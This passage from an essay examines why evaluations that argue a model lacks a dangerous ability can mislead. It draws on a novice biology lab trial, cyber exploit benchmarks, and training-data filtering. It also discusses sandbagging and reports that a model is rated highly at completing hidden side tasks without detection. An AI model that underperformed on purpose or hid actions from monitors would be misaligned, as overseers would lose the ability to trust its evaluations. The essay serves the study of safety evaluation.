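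A developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring the outcome and ignoring who contributed what. One version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research works this way. It depends on whether AI progress is running at double its usual pace and whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase, so it can be met even if human researchers still make the decisions that models make badly. But the outcome appears only after the ability exists.

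*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements Anthropic made in November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the pace of its research and the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The company would therefore have had no reason to act if it had relied only on tests of the model.

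### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with risky biology took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus.

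Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the AI made no detectable difference. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but most still failed to complete all three, whereas retrying might have been enough in software.

The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, and people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage or a later one. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

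The models were poor at helping people assemble pieces of DNA. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had no way to tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Tests on a computer had suggested something quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to or above expert level. Both results can be correct, because problems on a screen test what someone can find out and work out, while laboratory work also requires practised hands and noticing when something has gone wrong. An evaluation that used only computer tasks would not have detected this, just as an IQ test did not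 detect EVR's trouble.

The experts' forecasts may be the most useful finding for judging inability arguments. Specialists expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the beginners without AI succeeded. Assembling DNA was harder than they expected. Together with forecasters who had good track records, the specialists predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. An inability argument depends on knowing which step will stop people, and the specialists, who were best placed to know, misjudged this.

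The trial does not show that AI is harmless in this area. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models tested are more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, put both models above the threshold for known weapons, meaning they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background.

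### The jump in hacking ability

In cybersecurity, the weak step has already improved suddenly. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines each ability separately in Claude Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several older benchmarks could not show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

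Evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. The number of serious flaws on public record among 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview was 262% higher in May than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched harder. In the code of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

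This is close to the five-step example, in which a weak step limits what a strong one can achieve. Models could already find flaws, so an improvement confined to writing exploits could change what the whole process achieved. A model that can write a working exploit can also check that a suspected flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is part of why users of Mythos Preview saw few false alarms. The two abilities can also come from different models. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, so testing each model alone could underestimate what someone can do with two.

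Scores on whole attacks were lower than scores on the parts. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top of two benchmarks made up of separate problems, but it succeeded in 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete operation. Its successor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 36.7%. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

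### Removing a skill on purpose

Some developers try to create a useful gap in a model's abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then used its own test of exploiting real security flaws to compare the model with a version trained on all the data.

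| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still more than twice as good as its predecessor. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training, so the cuts presumably affected only that later stage, and most of the improvement in hacking came from getting better at programming in general. The released model scored 65.7% on a hard test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

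Removing a skill is difficult when it consists mostly of skills the developer wants to keep. S.A. could lose grammar and keep arithmetic because the two depend on different parts of the brain. Hacking and ordinary programming overlap much more, since a programmer has to understand a flaw to fix it.

Dangerous knowledge in biology may be easier to separate from general ability, because some of it has few other uses. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They were also resistant to learning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods,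 which try to suppress the knowledge after a model has learned it, tend to fail within a few dozen steps of such training.

But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their context window, for example when a search tool had found it, much as J.C. used his organiser. Filtering removes what a model knows but leaves its ability to understand what it reads. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the general science it had kept.

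Durability matters most for open models, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it, and anyone can train it further. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. The institute warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates an irreversible risk of misuse. With so short a gap, a cut from 90.5% to 81% gains little time, especially since DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, was available anyway.

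### Testing the whole task

A developer could reply that evaluators already know this. They test complete tasks as well as parts, and they run trials with human users, who bring their own expertise and ways of working around gaps. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes what a team could accomplish from end to end, so a high average can't mislead anyone. The hacking simulations and the novice trial rightly follow the same principle of testing the whole task. In the same way, Shallice and Burgess learned more about their patients by sending them shopping than any battery of short tests had revealed.

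Such tests are slow, though, and models change quickly. The novice trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time (153 people, averaging 37 four-hour sessions each). New models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published system cards for new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. An eight-week trial of either of the first two, begun at its release, would still have been running when the next model came out.

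Whole-task tests also cover only the chosen task. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did each task separately, so even that trial did not test the whole process. There is usually more than one way to cause a harm, and a model that fails at one may succeed at another. Hacking tests are cheaper to repeat, but they use simulated networks. Anthropic's test of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign uses simulated people as targets. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a high level of risk, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test seemed too easy to measure anything more.

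Strong models create a further problem, because a test can only show that a model lacks an ability if the model fails it. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on observations that are closer to a clinician's notes on P.F. than to a score, having seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success.

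An inability argument also assumes that the model was doing its best. Developers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. One way neuropsychologists check whether people are exaggerating an injury is to give them a test with two choices per question. Someone who has really forgotten the answers will get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the company also rates the model among the best it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which makes this result slightly less reassuring.

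Step-by-step tests are still worth running alongside the larger ones. The novice trial found no effect on success in the whole process, and the researchers needed the results they had tracked for each stage to see that AI was helping. Tests of single steps are also easy enough to repeat for every new model, and they show where the model is weak.

Testers could then supply the weak step themselves and measure the rest. In the five-step example, this would raise the chance of success from 8% to 81%, showing the developer that the case for releasing the model depended on a single weakness. For a model like Mythos 5.2, whose weakness is judgement, specialists would choose the approach and correct the model's mistakes over several weeks, and testers would then check whether the resulting proposals still scored 3 out of 10.
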